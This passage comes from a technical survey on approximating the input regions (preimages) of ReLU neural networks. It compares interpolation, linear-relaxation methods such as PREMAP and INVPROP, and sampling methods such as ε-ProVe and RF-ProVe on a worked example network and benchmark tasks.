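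In the running example, y1 > y2 requires v12 < 2.5·v11 in the first hidden layer. Suppose the samples are the inputs (−1, 0) and (0, 1), where (v11, v12) is (0, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. The simple formula v11 > 0 is true throughout the required set and false at both samples. In terms of the inputs, it is x1 > x2, the over-approximation found by hand, which has a coverage of 1.17.

Adding the sample (1, 0.75), which gives v11 = 0.25 and v12 = 1.75, rules this formula out. The formula v12 < 3·v11 excludes all three samples and still contains the required set. At the input it becomes "x1 > x2 and x1 > 2·x2", which has an area of 1.75 and a coverage of 1.02. More samples can tighten the approximation, but they affect only its size, because the interpolant has to contain the required set whatever the samples are.

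Dathathri and colleagues use an interpolation algorithm that favours simple formulas. It proposes planes that separate the two sets, checks the resulting formula with a solver and uses any counterexample to improve it. The result is a union of polyhedra. They tested it on a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons that predicts which quadrant a point lies in. For the third quadrant, the over-approximation consisted of five polytopes and the under-approximation of two.

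For a larger network trained on the same task, with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, they used the approximations to test robustness, meaning whether the prediction stays the same when each coordinate changes by up to 0.5. The approximations settled this for 49 of 50 points in 1.4 seconds in total, not counting the time needed to compute them. The remaining point was undecided because the under-approximation excluded some of its neighbours while the over-approximation included them all.

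Another network balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its four inputs were the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Computing an over-approximation for each action took less than five minutes, and each result was a union of only two half-spaces. Dathathri and colleagues then replaced the network with a controller that pushed left whenever the state lay in the over-approximation for "left". Like the network, it scored the maximum of 200.

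They conclude that the approximation closely matches the preimage, but they do not report the coverage. The score is weak evidence for this conclusion because it depends only on the states that occur during play, and different controllers can reach the maximum score.

The short formulas were useful for proofs that also involve the physics of the pole. The solver proved in 0.124 seconds that if all four inputs start within 0.1 of zero, the angular velocity stays within 0.5 after one step. For a limit of 0.3, it found a counterexample in which the velocity reached 0.31. In a third experiment, on a simulated swimming robot with eight inputs, an over-approximation of the states that cause high torque served as a warning system. Checking one noisy observation took 0.14 seconds on average.

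Working layer by layer limits how much the running time grows with depth, but not with width. In Dathathri and colleagues' timings for the quadrant task, the running time grew almost linearly with the number of hidden layers and exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. Each check covers a single layer, but in the worst case the solver has to consider every combination of neuron states in that layer. The timings cover only two to four hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons, so the linear trend is based on just three depths. Layers in the ACAS Xu networks have 50 neurons, 2.5 times the largest width tested.

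### An input condition from a single proof

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) obtain an input condition from one solver query. They take A to be "the input equals this sample" and B to be the network together with the statement that it does not predict the sample's class. The two formulas share only the input variables, so every interpolant is a condition on the input that the sample satisfies and that guarantees the sample's class. The method doesn't need to free neurons one at a time or repeat the check after each change.

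Two formulas can have many interpolants. For the sample (1, 0) in the running network, the single point, the lower right quarter and the exact preimage all qualify. The region therefore depends on the proof and on the algorithm that extracts the interpolant. In Labbaf and colleagues' tests, one algorithm left every input coordinate fixed at its original value, so its region was a single point. Another relaxed every coordinate, but its conditions for an MNIST network contained about 67,000 equations and inequalities on average.

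A third algorithm gave more manageable conditions. On a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, the algorithm took 0.04 seconds per sample and returned 51 constraints on average. On the MNIST network, which has a hidden layer of 200 neurons, it took about 10 seconds and returned 209. Removing every unnecessary constraint cut the 51 constraints to about four but raised the time to 17 seconds. The same reduction timed out on the MNIST network.

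These MNIST times are for networks with a single hidden layer. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) report that the method scales poorly to deeper networks. They attribute this to giving the solver the whole network without any information about how the network processes the sample. Their new version fixes selected neurons in the state they have at the sample, so the solver doesn't have to consider both states. For other neurons, it only suggests which state to try first.

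Kolárik and colleagues select the neurons by moving from the sample towards another class and observing which neurons change state along the way. They report that this approach can handle deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not. Fixing more neurons makes the query easier but can shrink the region, so the user again has to choose how much of the activation pattern to keep.

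## Bounding the preimage from inside and outside with linear relaxations

A linear relaxation encloses a neuron's output between two straight lines without fixing the neuron as active or inactive. Fixing the state would make the output exactly linear, but would leave out every input that puts the neuron in the other state. Relaxing every neuron left undecided encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input. One gives an under-approximation of the preimage and the other an over-approximation, without a starting input or a solver. Both approximations can be very loose at first, so most of the work goes into splitting the domain into parts where the lines fit more closely.

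### Two lines around an undecided ReLU

Suppose the sum z entering a neuron lies between l and u for all inputs in some region. If u is at most 0, the neuron outputs 0 throughout the region, and if l is at least 0, it outputs z. If l < 0 < u, its state is undecided, and a linear relaxation replaces it by two bounds:

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope a can be anything from 0 to 1. It matches the ReLU exactly for negative z if a = 0, and for positive z if a = 1. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −l·u/(u − l). This is 1 if z runs from −2 to 2 and 0.25 if z runs from −0.5 to 0.5, which is why smaller regions give tighter bounds.

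To bound a margin such as y1 − y2 from below, we first write it in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs. We then replace each undecided neuron with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if its coefficient is negative. The result is linear in the sums entering that layer, and therefore in the outputs of the layer before it. Repeating this back to the input gives a linear function p(x) that never exceeds the margin in the region. Swapping the lower and upper lines gives a linear function q(x) that is never below the margin.

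The margin is positive wherever p(x) > 0, so the inputs with p(x) > 0 form an under-approximation of the preimage. Since q(x) > 0 wherever the margin is positive, the inputs with q(x) > 0 form an over-approximation. If the property consists of several inequalities, each has its own p and q. The under-approximation is then the set of inputs where every p is positive, and the over-approximation is the set where every q is positive. Each approximation is a single polytope.

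### One pass through the running network

Over the whole square, all four hidden neurons are undecided. Interval arithmetic gives the following ranges, which for this network happen to be exact.

| Neuron | Range of the sum z | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| v11 | −2 to 2 | 0.5·z + 1 |
| v12 | −2 to 2 | 0.5·z + 1 |
| v21 | −0.4 to 1 | (z + 0.4)/1.4 |
| v22 | −1 to 0.2 | (z + 1)/6 |

The margin y1 − y2 equals 2·v21 − 2·v22. For the lower bound, we replace v21 by its lower line with slope 1, which is simply its sum, and v22 by its upper line. Writing both sums in terms of the first layer gives

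y1 − y2 ≥ (7/6)·v11 − (13/30)·v12 − 1/3

Now v11 has a positive coefficient, so we replace it by x1 − x2, again with slope 1. We replace v12 by its upper line, 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1. The result is

p(x) = 0.95·x1 − 1.383·x2 − 0.767

or, in whole numbers, the condition 57·x1 − 83·x2 > 46. Within the square, this is a triangle with an area of 0.934, or 54% of the preimage. The lower right quarter found by hand covers slightly more, 58%.

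Other slopes would make this region smaller. Lowering the slope for v21 to 0.5 reduces coverage to 40%, and a slope of 0 leaves no region. A single pass therefore cannot cover more than 54%.

The upper bound q(x) excludes no part of the square, so the over-approximation is the whole square, with a coverage of 2.33. With all lower slopes set to 1, q(x) is (13·x1 − 47·x2 + 80)/35, which is positive everywhere in the square. Other lower slopes don't help, because the bound stays positive at all four corners. At (−1, 1), for example, the sum entering v21 is 0, but v21's upper line equals 0.29 there, which adds 0.57 to the bound on the margin.

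### What one split achieves

We can now divide the square in two and repeat the calculation in each half, with new ranges for the neurons. The table shows the total area for four possible splits, using the best slopes in each half.

| Split | Under-approximation: area | Coverage | Over-approximation: area | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.934 | 0.54 | 4 | 2.33 |
| x1 at 0 | 1.147 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.33 |
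| x2 at 0 | 1.211 | 0.71 | 4 | 2.33 |
| v11 on or off | 0.934 | 0.54 | 1.96 | 1.14 |
| v12 on or off | 1.536 | 0.90 | 4 | 2.33 |

Splitting on v12 is best for the under-approximation. If v12 is off, v21 must be on or at zero and v22 must be off, so the under-approximation covers the whole piece of the preimage with area 1. Splitting on v11 doesn't help, because the lower bound already used x1 − x2, which is the exact value of v11 wherever v11 is on. For the over-approximation, splitting on v11 is best. If v11 is off, the margin cannot be positive, so this split rules out half the square, while splitting on v12 rules out nothing.

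Splitting on v22 in the half where v12 is on makes the under-approximation exact. If v22 is off, the lower bound becomes 0.6·x1 − 1.4·x2, which gives the other piece of the preimage. Two splits are enough, although the square has six regions with different activation patterns.

### How PREMAP chooses its splits

PREMAP automates this process. In its journal version of 2025, Zhang and colleagues added over-approximations to an earlier method that computed only under-approximations. The algorithm works as follows:

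1. Compute one polytope for the whole domain.
2. Choose the part of the domain where the polytope and the preimage differ most in volume.
3. Split that part in two and compute a new polytope for each half.
4. Repeat until the total volume reaches a target or the number of splits reaches a limit.

PREMAP estimates the volumes in the second step by running the network on random points. After our example network is split on v12, the half with v12 off has no gap and the half with v12 on has a gap of 0.18, so PREMAP would continue with the latter. Sampling errors can lead to a poor choice, but they can't make a polytope wrong, because the guarantee comes from the linear bounds.

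The user decides beforehand whether PREMAP splits on inputs or on neurons. To split on an input, PREMAP halves that input's range. It chooses the input by trying each one, computing the resulting polytopes and picking the split with the best volume. In the running network, this is the split on x2. The common rule of choosing the input with the widest range would not distinguish between the inputs here, because both ranges have length 2.

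Early on, every split may leave the under-approximation empty, so no input looks better to split on than another. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a smoothed score that also takes into account how close the sample points are to satisfying the bounds. For under-approximations on three control tasks, this reduced the number of polytopes by 44% and the running time by 51% on average, compared with their earlier rule.

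When PREMAP splits on neurons, it picks the undecided neuron that divides the sample points most evenly. In our example network, v11 and v12 both divide the square exactly in half, so they tie under this rule, although only splitting on v12 improves the under-approximation.

Neuron splits also make it difficult to express the final answer as a union of polytopes that do not overlap, because the boundary where a neuron in a later layer switches is generally not flat. Zhang and colleagues replace this boundary with a plane and write that any linear function between the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's sum can define it. The plane keeps the polytopes from overlapping, but it does not by itself ensure that they lie inside the preimage.

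In the running network, −0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 − 0.5 is a lower bound on the sum entering v22. It is negative in the whole square except at one corner, so a cut based on its sign would treat v22 as off almost everywhere. The margin would then appear to be 2·v21, which is never negative, and nearly the whole square would be accepted as an under-approximation for y1 ≥ y2, even though the margin at (0, 1) is −0.2. Requiring the upper bound to be negative on the "off" side and the lower bound to be positive on the "on" side is safe, but it leaves out the strip between the two sides. This problem does not occur in the first hidden layer, where the sums are linear and the two bounds coincide.

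### Choosing slopes and multipliers by volume

Each undecided neuron has a free slope, and PREMAP adjusts the slopes to make the polytope as large or as small as possible. It cannot simply count the sample points in the polytope, because a tiny change in a slope usually leaves the count unchanged and gives no indication of which direction is better. Zhang and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function in two steps:

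- A point normally counts as 1 if its bound is positive and as 0 otherwise. They use the sigmoid function instead, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and gives 0.12 for a bound of −2, 0.5 for 0 and 0.88 for 2.
- If a property has several inequalities, the smallest bound decides whether a point is inside. They replace this minimum with −log(Σ exp(−p)), where the sum runs over all the bounds p. For bounds of 1 and 3, this gives 0.87 instead of 1.

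PREMAP can then improve all the slopes together by gradient ascent. Ordinary verifiers tune the same slopes to raise the bound's worst value over the region. This is the right aim for proving that a whole region has the property, but a bound with a better worst value may cover less of the region.

A second set of adjustable numbers makes better use of neuron splits. After splitting a neuron, the earlier version of PREMAP used that neuron's exact output but ignored what the split implied for other neurons. With this limitation, the split on v12 in the running example would raise coverage to only 0.74 instead of 0.90. Computing new ranges with linear programs would be slow because it takes two programs per neuron.

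PREMAP instead uses Lagrange multipliers. If a neuron's sum z is at least 0 in a subregion, then subtracting β·z, with β ≥ 0, from a margin never raises the margin. Any lower bound on the result is therefore also a lower bound on the margin. The subtraction can improve this bound by canceling terms that the relaxation bounds loosely.

For example, let s = ReLU(a) and t = ReLU(b), with a and b between −1 and 1. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has input s − t and a split has fixed it as on, so s ≥ t. We want to show that the margin 0.5 + s − 1.5·t is nonnegative. At a = b = 0, the lower line for s gives 0 and the upper line for t gives 0.5, so the plain bound is −0.25. Subtracting s − t, with β = 1, leaves 0.5 − 0.5·t. This is at least 0.25 at a = b = 0 and nonnegative throughout the subregion, so the bound now covers all of it.

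If the split neuron is in the first layer, its sum is already linear in the input, so the multiplier cancels nothing and only lowers the bound in the subregion. PREMAP tunes the multipliers together with the slopes.

### Results for parking spaces and handwritten digits

The simplest test uses a two-input network that assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots, one in each quadrant. Zhang and colleagues set target coverages of 0.90 for under-approximations and 1.10 for over-approximations. They compared PREMAP with the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret.

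| Parking lot | Exact: polytopes | Exact: seconds | PREMAP, under: polytopes | Coverage | Seconds | PREMAP, over: polytopes | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3,111 | 4 | 0.957 | 1.1 | 4 | 1.092 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 20 | 3,197 | 4 | 0.948 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.074 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3,184 | 3 | 0.952 | 1.1 | 4 | 1.098 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 15 | 3,207 | 3 | 0.922 | 1.1 | 3 | 1.061 | 1.0 |

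PREMAP was almost 3,000 times faster, but the exact method's times are weak evidence of how fast exact computation could be. According to the appendix, the network has one hidden layer of 20 neurons (the introductory example describes two layers of ten). The exact method took about 3 milliseconds per conceivable activation pattern, as it did on the VCAS networks, but with two inputs at most 211 of the roughly one million patterns can occur.

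The exact preimage for the VCAS networks consists of 131 polytopes. PREMAP needed an average of 15 polytopes and 11 seconds to under-approximate it with a coverage of 0.91, and a single polytope to over-approximate it with a coverage of 1.04. Results varied between networks and advisories. For a different advisory, one over-approximation took 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

The MNIST tests used a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons. The domain was a small neighbourhood of one image, and the property was that the network predicts the correct class. In the first test, every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to a fixed amount. PREMAP split on neurons and aimed for a coverage of 0.75.

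| Maximum change | No multipliers: polytopes | Coverage | Seconds | With multipliers: polytopes | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 1.000 | 3 | 2 | 1.000 | 3 |
| 0.07 | 247 | 0.752 | 131 | 40 | 0.756 | 29 |
| 0.08 | 522 | 0.751 | 306 | 290 | 0.751 | 218 |
| 0.09 | 733 | 0.165 | 507 | 563 | 0.751 | 366 |

The multipliers reduced the work at 0.07 and 0.08. At 0.09, PREMAP reached the target only with the multipliers. The work grows very quickly with the size of the neighbourhood. Going from 0.06 to 0.07 lengthens each side by a sixth, which in 784 dimensions multiplies the volume by up to 10⁵².

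In the second test, the pixels in a small patch could take any value and the others stayed fixed. PREMAP covered the whole preimage for a 3 × 3 patch at the centre, but only 43% of it for a 4 × 4 patch, even with multipliers and 678 polytopes. It covered 86% for a 7 × 7 patch in the corner with seven polytopes, but only 21% for an 8 × 7 patch there.

Over-approximations were possible for much larger patches, such as 16 × 16 in the corner, with a coverage of 1.25. This is partly because the target is easier. If the network classifies at least 80% of the neighbourhood correctly, the neighbourhood itself is an over-approximation with a coverage of at most 1.25. The multipliers made no difference here because the optimisation left them close to 0.

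### Using the output constraint with INVPROP

PREMAP computes the range of each neuron over the input domain before it considers the output property. If the domain is large, these ranges are wide and the relaxation is loose. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) reduces this problem with INVPROP, an algorithm that over-approximates the preimage. Every input in the preimage satisfies the output property by definition, so INVPROP can use that property to narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons.

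For a given direction c, INVPROP seeks the minimum of c·x over the preimage. Any lower bound on this minimum gives an inequality that the whole preimage satisfies, and the inequalities from several directions define a polytope that contains the preimage. Computing the minimum exactly would require a binary variable for each neuron that could be active or inactive. Linear relaxations turn the problem into a linear program, but solving a separate program for every neuron and direction is too slow.

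Kotha and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, which looks for the best bound obtainable with multipliers. If the property is "the margin is at least m" and γ ≥ 0, every input in the preimage satisfies

c·x ≥ c·x − γ·(margin − m) ≥ c·x − γ·(q(x) − m)

The first inequality holds because the margin is at least m, and the second because q(x) is an upper bound on the margin. The expression on the right is linear, so its minimum over a box is at a corner. Every γ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can improve γ and the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any time, without needing a linear programming solver.

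In the running network, the preimage of the stronger property y1 − y2 ≥ 1 has an area of 3/7 within the square. With lower slopes of 0, the upper bound on the margin y1 − y2 is (5/14)·(x1 − x2) + 9/7. The multiplier γ = 2.8 then gives x1 − x2 ≥ −0.8, compared with −2 from the square alone. The part of the square that satisfies this bound is still 7.7 times the size of the preimage.

INVPROP now applies the same calculation to the sums entering the hidden neurons, starting from the last layer:

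1. The property requires v21 to be at least 0.5. Its upper line, (z + 0.4)/1.4, reaches 0.5 only at z = 0.3, so the sum is at least 0.3 and v21 is on.
2. Since v21 now equals its sum, 0.5·v11 − 0.2·v12 must be at least 0.5, so v11 is at least 1. Its upper line, 0.5·z + 1, reaches 1 at z = 0, so x1 − x2 is at least 0.
3. Since v11 now equals x1 − x2, the bound becomes x1 − x2 ≥ 1.

This region has an area of 0.5 and a coverage of 1.17. The narrowed ranges hold for every direction, so bounding 3·x1 − 7·x2 as well takes little extra work. This gives 3·x1 − 7·x2 ≥ 5, and the two inequalities together describe the preimage exactly, which is possible only because the preimage is convex. For a nonconvex preimage, such inequalities can at best describe the smallest convex region containing it, unless the algorithm also splits the domain.

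In larger networks, narrowing one range can help narrow others in both earlier and later layers, so INVPROP goes through the network repeatedly. On one control benchmark, Kotha and colleagues found that the repeated passes tightened the hidden-layer bounds by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the region by four orders of magnitude.

Their headline result comes from the same benchmark, where the task was to enclose the states from which a simple controlled system with two inputs would reach an obstacle up to ten steps later. INVPROP's region had 1.46 times the volume of the preimage, while the region from ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method available, had about 4,021 times the volume. INVPROP took 18 seconds and ReBreach-LP took 43, although only ReBreach-LP split the domain. Kotha and colleagues note that ReBreach-LP's bounds weaken with each step, so the difference would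 be smaller over a single step. For a quadrotor with six inputs, they report bounds 257 times tighter, computed in less than a third of the time.

### PREMAP and INVPROP compared

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the parking task, where INVPROP gave tighter over-approximations in less time for all four lots. Its average coverage was 1.059 in 0.84 seconds, compared with 1.081 in 1.15 seconds for PREMAP. For under-approximations, PREMAP had an average coverage of 0.945 in 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.909 in 2.4 seconds for INVPROP. INVPROP was not designed for under-approximations, so Zhang and colleagues derived them from over-approximations for the opposite property, which doesn't directly give a list of separate polytopes.

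They also compared PREMAP with a later version of INVPROP on networks that control a pole on a cart, a lunar lander and an aircraft joining a formation. The targets were 0.75 and 1.25.

| Task | Method | Under: polytopes | Coverage | Seconds | Over: polytopes | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | INVPROP | 81 | 0.760 | 20 | 196 | 1.119 | 225 |
| | PREMAP | 25 | 0.766 | 13 | 8 | 1.242 | 6 |
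| Lunar lander | INVPROP | 256 | 0.756 | 325 | 221 | 1.378 | 358 |
| | PREMAP | 12 | 0.759 | 8 | 90 | 1.247 | 50 |
| Formation flight | INVPROP | 295 | 0.441 | 361 | 205 | 1.876 | 361 |
| | PREMAP | 20 | 0.765 | 13 | 13 | 1.232 | 9 |

PREMAP was clearly better on the lander and formation tasks, where INVPROP missed three of the four targets or took much longer. The times for the cart's over-approximation are not directly comparable, because INVPROP ended with a tighter region.

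The comparison mainly shows the value of choosing splits carefully, which was not the focus of INVPROP. Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks do not include the ten-step control problem on which INVPROP gained most from the output constraint. PREMAP's splitting could also be combined with INVPROP's narrower ranges, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but this would take more computation in deep networks. Narrowing every layer's ranges requires a pass back to the input for each layer, so the computation grows with the square of the depth, whereas the computation PREMAP needs to use the output property grows linearly. Kotha and colleagues suggest using the output constraint only for layers close to the output.

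### Better choices of neurons

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, present PREMAP2, which improves neuron splitting in four main ways:

- **Choice of neuron.** PREMAP2 combines four scores that estimate how much error a neuron's relaxation causes, instead of looking for an even division of the samples.
- **Ranges.** After a split, it uses linear bounds to work out what the neuron's new state implies for earlier layers and the input, and then updates the later layers.
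- **Sampling.** PREMAP draws its points once, so each further split leaves fewer points in a subregion. PREMAP2 draws new ones when too few are left.
- **Shortcuts.** When computing an under-approximation, it drops a branch in which no sample has the property. If the samples missed a small part of the preimage, the result covers less but is still correct.

PREMAP2 also applies each branch's approximation only where the split neuron actually has the assigned state. This avoids the problem with replacing a curved boundary by a plane, but the resulting pieces may not be polytopes.

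In tests with random combinations of scores, the scores based on relaxation error were associated with faster progress and the even-division rule with slower progress. Björklund and colleagues tuned the score weights on the same kinds of task they used for the final comparison, so the measured gain may be slightly too high. When they switched off the improvements one at a time, the new scores made the most difference, followed by the shortcuts. Updating the ranges had only a minor effect because the extra computation offset part of the gain.

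The main test used 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, in which a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours. The table shows the share of under-approximations that reached 0.90 coverage within ten minutes. A case counts as hard if at least one tested method had to split.

| Network | PREMAP, all cases | PREMAP2, all cases | PREMAP, hard cases | PREMAP2, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
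| Fully connected, 3 layers of 300 neurons | 50% | 85% | 32% | 79% |
| Convolutional | 36% | 70% | 30% | 68% |

Björklund and colleagues had to adapt the original PREMAP to run on convolutional networks. The convolutional networks were harder than the fully connected ones, despite having fewer weights, because their first layer alone has 28,800 neurons. ProbSpec, which splits only on inputs, completed about 5% of the hard cases.

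On the control tasks, PREMAP2 was also much faster than PREMAP when both had to split on neurons. For the cart and pole, PREMAP reached a coverage of 0.27 in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 reached 0.78 in 21 seconds. But Zhang and colleagues had already reached 0.755 in 31 seconds on the same domain, using the original PREMAP with input splits. For formation flight, PREMAP with input splits reached 0.75 in about three minutes, while PREMAP2 with neuron splits reached only 0.47 in ten minutes. The machines may have differed, but the results suggest that input splits can still be the better choice when there are few inputs.

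Both programs only estimate coverage, but PREMAP2 adds a confidence interval. At every split, PREMAP2 repeatedly resamples the points and recalculates the volumes, using the same resampled points for both halves so that their errors stay correlated. With 2,000 points, the interval was less than one percentage point wide in most tasks.

### Cuts that are not parallel to the axes

Splitting on inputs produces boxes, whose sides can't follow a diagonal boundary. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y between 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The output is never above 1, but splitting on inputs can't prove this with these linear bounds.

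The box that contains the corner (1, 1), with side lengths d and e, includes points on both sides of the line x = y, so the second neuron is undecided. The upper line then bounds the output by 1 + d·e/(d + e), which is 1.5 for the full square. Each split reduces the excess over 1 but never eliminates it. A single cut along x = y decides the neuron's state and settles the question.

This problem is more serious for verification than for approximating a preimage. A verifier must settle every part of the domain, including the box at the corner, whereas a preimage method can stop when the unsettled parts are small enough.

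PREMAP's neuron splits in the first hidden layer are already cuts of this kind. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, adds new coordinates for the input, one of which measures the distance from the cut. A box in these coordinates can have a side along the cut, so fast interval methods can use the cut. For a neuron in a later layer, DCut creates up to three subproblems: one where the lower bound on the neuron's sum is at least 0, one where the upper bound is at most 0, and one for the strip in between. It therefore doesn't have to replace a curved boundary with a single plane. DCut also keeps the ranges it found before each cut.

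On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, which splits on inputs, in 93.5% of cases. In one case, it proved the property with 64 final subproblems instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because it solves linear programs to find the range of each new coordinate. DCut only proves properties or finds counterexamples, so its effect on coverage has not been tested. The subregions it proves safe could form part of an under-approximation.

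### Where many inputs are still a problem

Splitting on inputs works well for the control networks, which have at most eight inputs. An input split can decide the states of many neurons at once, while a neuron split is guaranteed to decide only one. On a small domain for the cart and pole, PREMAP needed three polytopes with input splits and 106 with neuron splits. But for an image with 784 pixels, halving every input once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes. Even to choose a single split, PREMAP would have to compute bounds for both halves of each of the 784 inputs, which can exceed a GPU's memory.

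Splitting on neurons avoids this problem, but the number of undecided neurons then limits the method. In the MNIST tests, PREMAP needed two polytopes when all 784 pixels could change by 0.06, but failed to reach its target when 16 central pixels could take any value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect the output more and leave more neurons undecided. The difficulty therefore depends on more than the number of inputs. None of the image tests covers the domain of all possible images, which would leave far more neurons undecided than the domains tested.

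INVPROP faces a different limit. With two inputs, Kotha and colleagues could use 40 directions to follow the outline of the preimage closely. With many inputs, they expect the method to work best for boxes, which need only two inequalities per input, and to struggle with more complicated shapes. Even a box that fits tightly along each axis can be a poor description, because if every side is 1% too long, the volume in 784 dimensions is about 2,400 times too large. INVPROP also helped to verify networks with up to 8,112 inputs, but this only required checking whether a small neighbourhood contained any misclassified input, not describing the shape of the preimage.

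## Regions that may contain a bounded share of errors

PREMAP often needs many small regions along the boundary of the preimage because its bounds have to hold for every input. If a small share of wrong inputs is acceptable, random sampling can replace the proof. Sampling only requires running the network, so it works for any architecture. The number of samples needed to test one region doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

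### The relaxed task

In their 2026 work on preimage bounds, Marzari and colleagues define a version of the problem that allows errors. A method must return a set of regions that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, meets two conditions:

- the regions cover at least a share c of the preimage's volume
- wrong inputs, which lack the output property, make up at most a share ε of the regions' own volume

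Here ε is a share of volume, whereas for Dingliwal and colleagues it was the amount by which a margin may fall short. Coverage counts only the correct part of the regions. Together, the regions may include wrong inputs and miss part of the preimage, so they are neither an under-approximation nor an over-approximation.

In the running example, the lower right quarter of the square contains no errors and has a coverage of 0.58. Raising its upper edge from x2 = 0 to x2 = 0.05 adds another part of the preimage, but also a triangle of wrong inputs with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.05) and (0.117, 0.05). Coverage rises to 0.61, and 0.28% of the box is wrong. This is acceptable if ε is 0.5%. Raising the edge to 0.1 would make 1.06% of the box wrong, which is too much.

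### How many samples a box needs

Let p be the share of a box that has the property. If we draw n independent random points from the box, the probability that all of them have the property is pⁿ. For a box whose share p is below the required purity R, this probability is less than Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ = δ and solving for n gives

n = ln δ / ln R

For δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, which allows errors in up to 0.5% of the box, n is 6.908/0.00501, or 1,379 points after rounding up. The test accepts the box only if all 1,379 points have the property. Marzari and colleagues base this on a 1942 result by the statistician S. S. Wilks.

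Raising the confidence by lowering δ to one in a million only doubles the required sample, to 2,757 points, while lowering the permitted error share to 0.05% multiplies it by ten. No finite sample can show that a box is free of errors.

The test also rejects many acceptable boxes, as three versions of the box in the running network show.

| Upper edge of the box | Share of errors | Chance of passing |
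|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0.02 | 0.05% | 53% |
| x2 = 0.05 | 0.28% | 2% |
| x2 = 0.1 | 1.06% | less than one in a million |

### Testing and splitting with ε-ProVe

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced ε-ProVe, which starts with the whole domain and draws random points from it. If all the points have the property, the method accepts the box, and if none has it, the method discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and tests each half with new points. It drops a mixed box that has reached the smallest permitted size. (The ε in the method's name stands for this smallest side length.)

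Suppose we apply the method to the running network, always halve the boxes, and stop at a side length of 1/8. It accepts the lower right quarter as a single box and uses 12 smaller ones along the two sloping sides of the preimage. These 13 boxes have a coverage of 0.92, whereas two inequalities describe the preimage exactly. Halving the smallest side length would roughly halve the missing area and double the number of boxes.

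On three networks with two inputs, ε-ProVe found 98% to 99% of the region where the property holds in less than half a second, while an exact count took more than three hours. On a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, it took about a minute and found an estimated 96%, based on a separate random sample.

ε-ProVe can also show where the ACAS Xu networks violate the property that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score, for which Reluplex found only single counterexamples. Marzari and colleagues tested 32 networks that violate the property. A million random points per network put the violations at between 0.15% and 2.8% of the domain. ε-ProVe located most of the remaining volume in 4 to 28 seconds, using between 601 and 2,875 boxes per network. The choice of splits mattered a lot. On one network, splits that separated the good samples from the bad ones led to 2,462 boxes, while splits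 on randomly chosen inputs led to 22,853.

For one network, ε-ProVe accepted the whole domain after one test, and a formal verifier confirmed that the property holds throughout it. The test alone could not have ruled out violations, because ε-ProVe draws 3,500 points per box, and a network with violations in 0.01% of the domain would pass such a test about 70% of the time.

To check the error limit, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned for one small network. Only two boxes contained violations, with shares of 0.03% and 0.05%. They give the limit as 0.05%, but R = 0.995 allows 0.5%, so even the larger share was only a tenth of what was allowed.

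### Proposing boxes with random trees

ε-ProVe's boxes never overlap, and a poor split early on affects all the boxes that follow from it. RF-ProVe, the method in Marzari and colleagues' 2026 work, instead takes boxes from many decision trees. It borrows the trees from random forests, a standard classifier in which many randomised trees vote on the class of an input, but it leaves out the vote:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the domain and run the network to see which have the property.
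2. Train many trees to predict the property from the input, each on a different random selection of these points.
3. From each tree, take the leaves in which all training points have the property. Each leaf is a box.
4. Accept a box straight away if it contains at least n training points. Otherwise, draw n new points from it and accept it only if all of them have the property.
5. After each tree, estimate the coverage of all accepted boxes with another random sample, and stop once it reaches the target.

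Unlike the trees of Gopinath and colleagues, which split on neuron states, these trees split on the inputs. They have at most five levels, so each box adds at most five inequalities to the limits of the domain, and one tree can give at most 16 boxes.

### Results on control tasks

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and PREMAP on VCAS and the three control tasks used to test PREMAP. They set δ to 0.001 and the permitted error share to 0.5%. The coverage targets were 0.90 for VCAS and formation flight (the benchmark Dubinsrejoin) and 0.75 for the other two control tasks.

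| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Errors | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 0.908 | 0% | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 0.905 | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 0.905 | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cart and pole | PREMAP | 66 | 0.755 | 0% | 32 |
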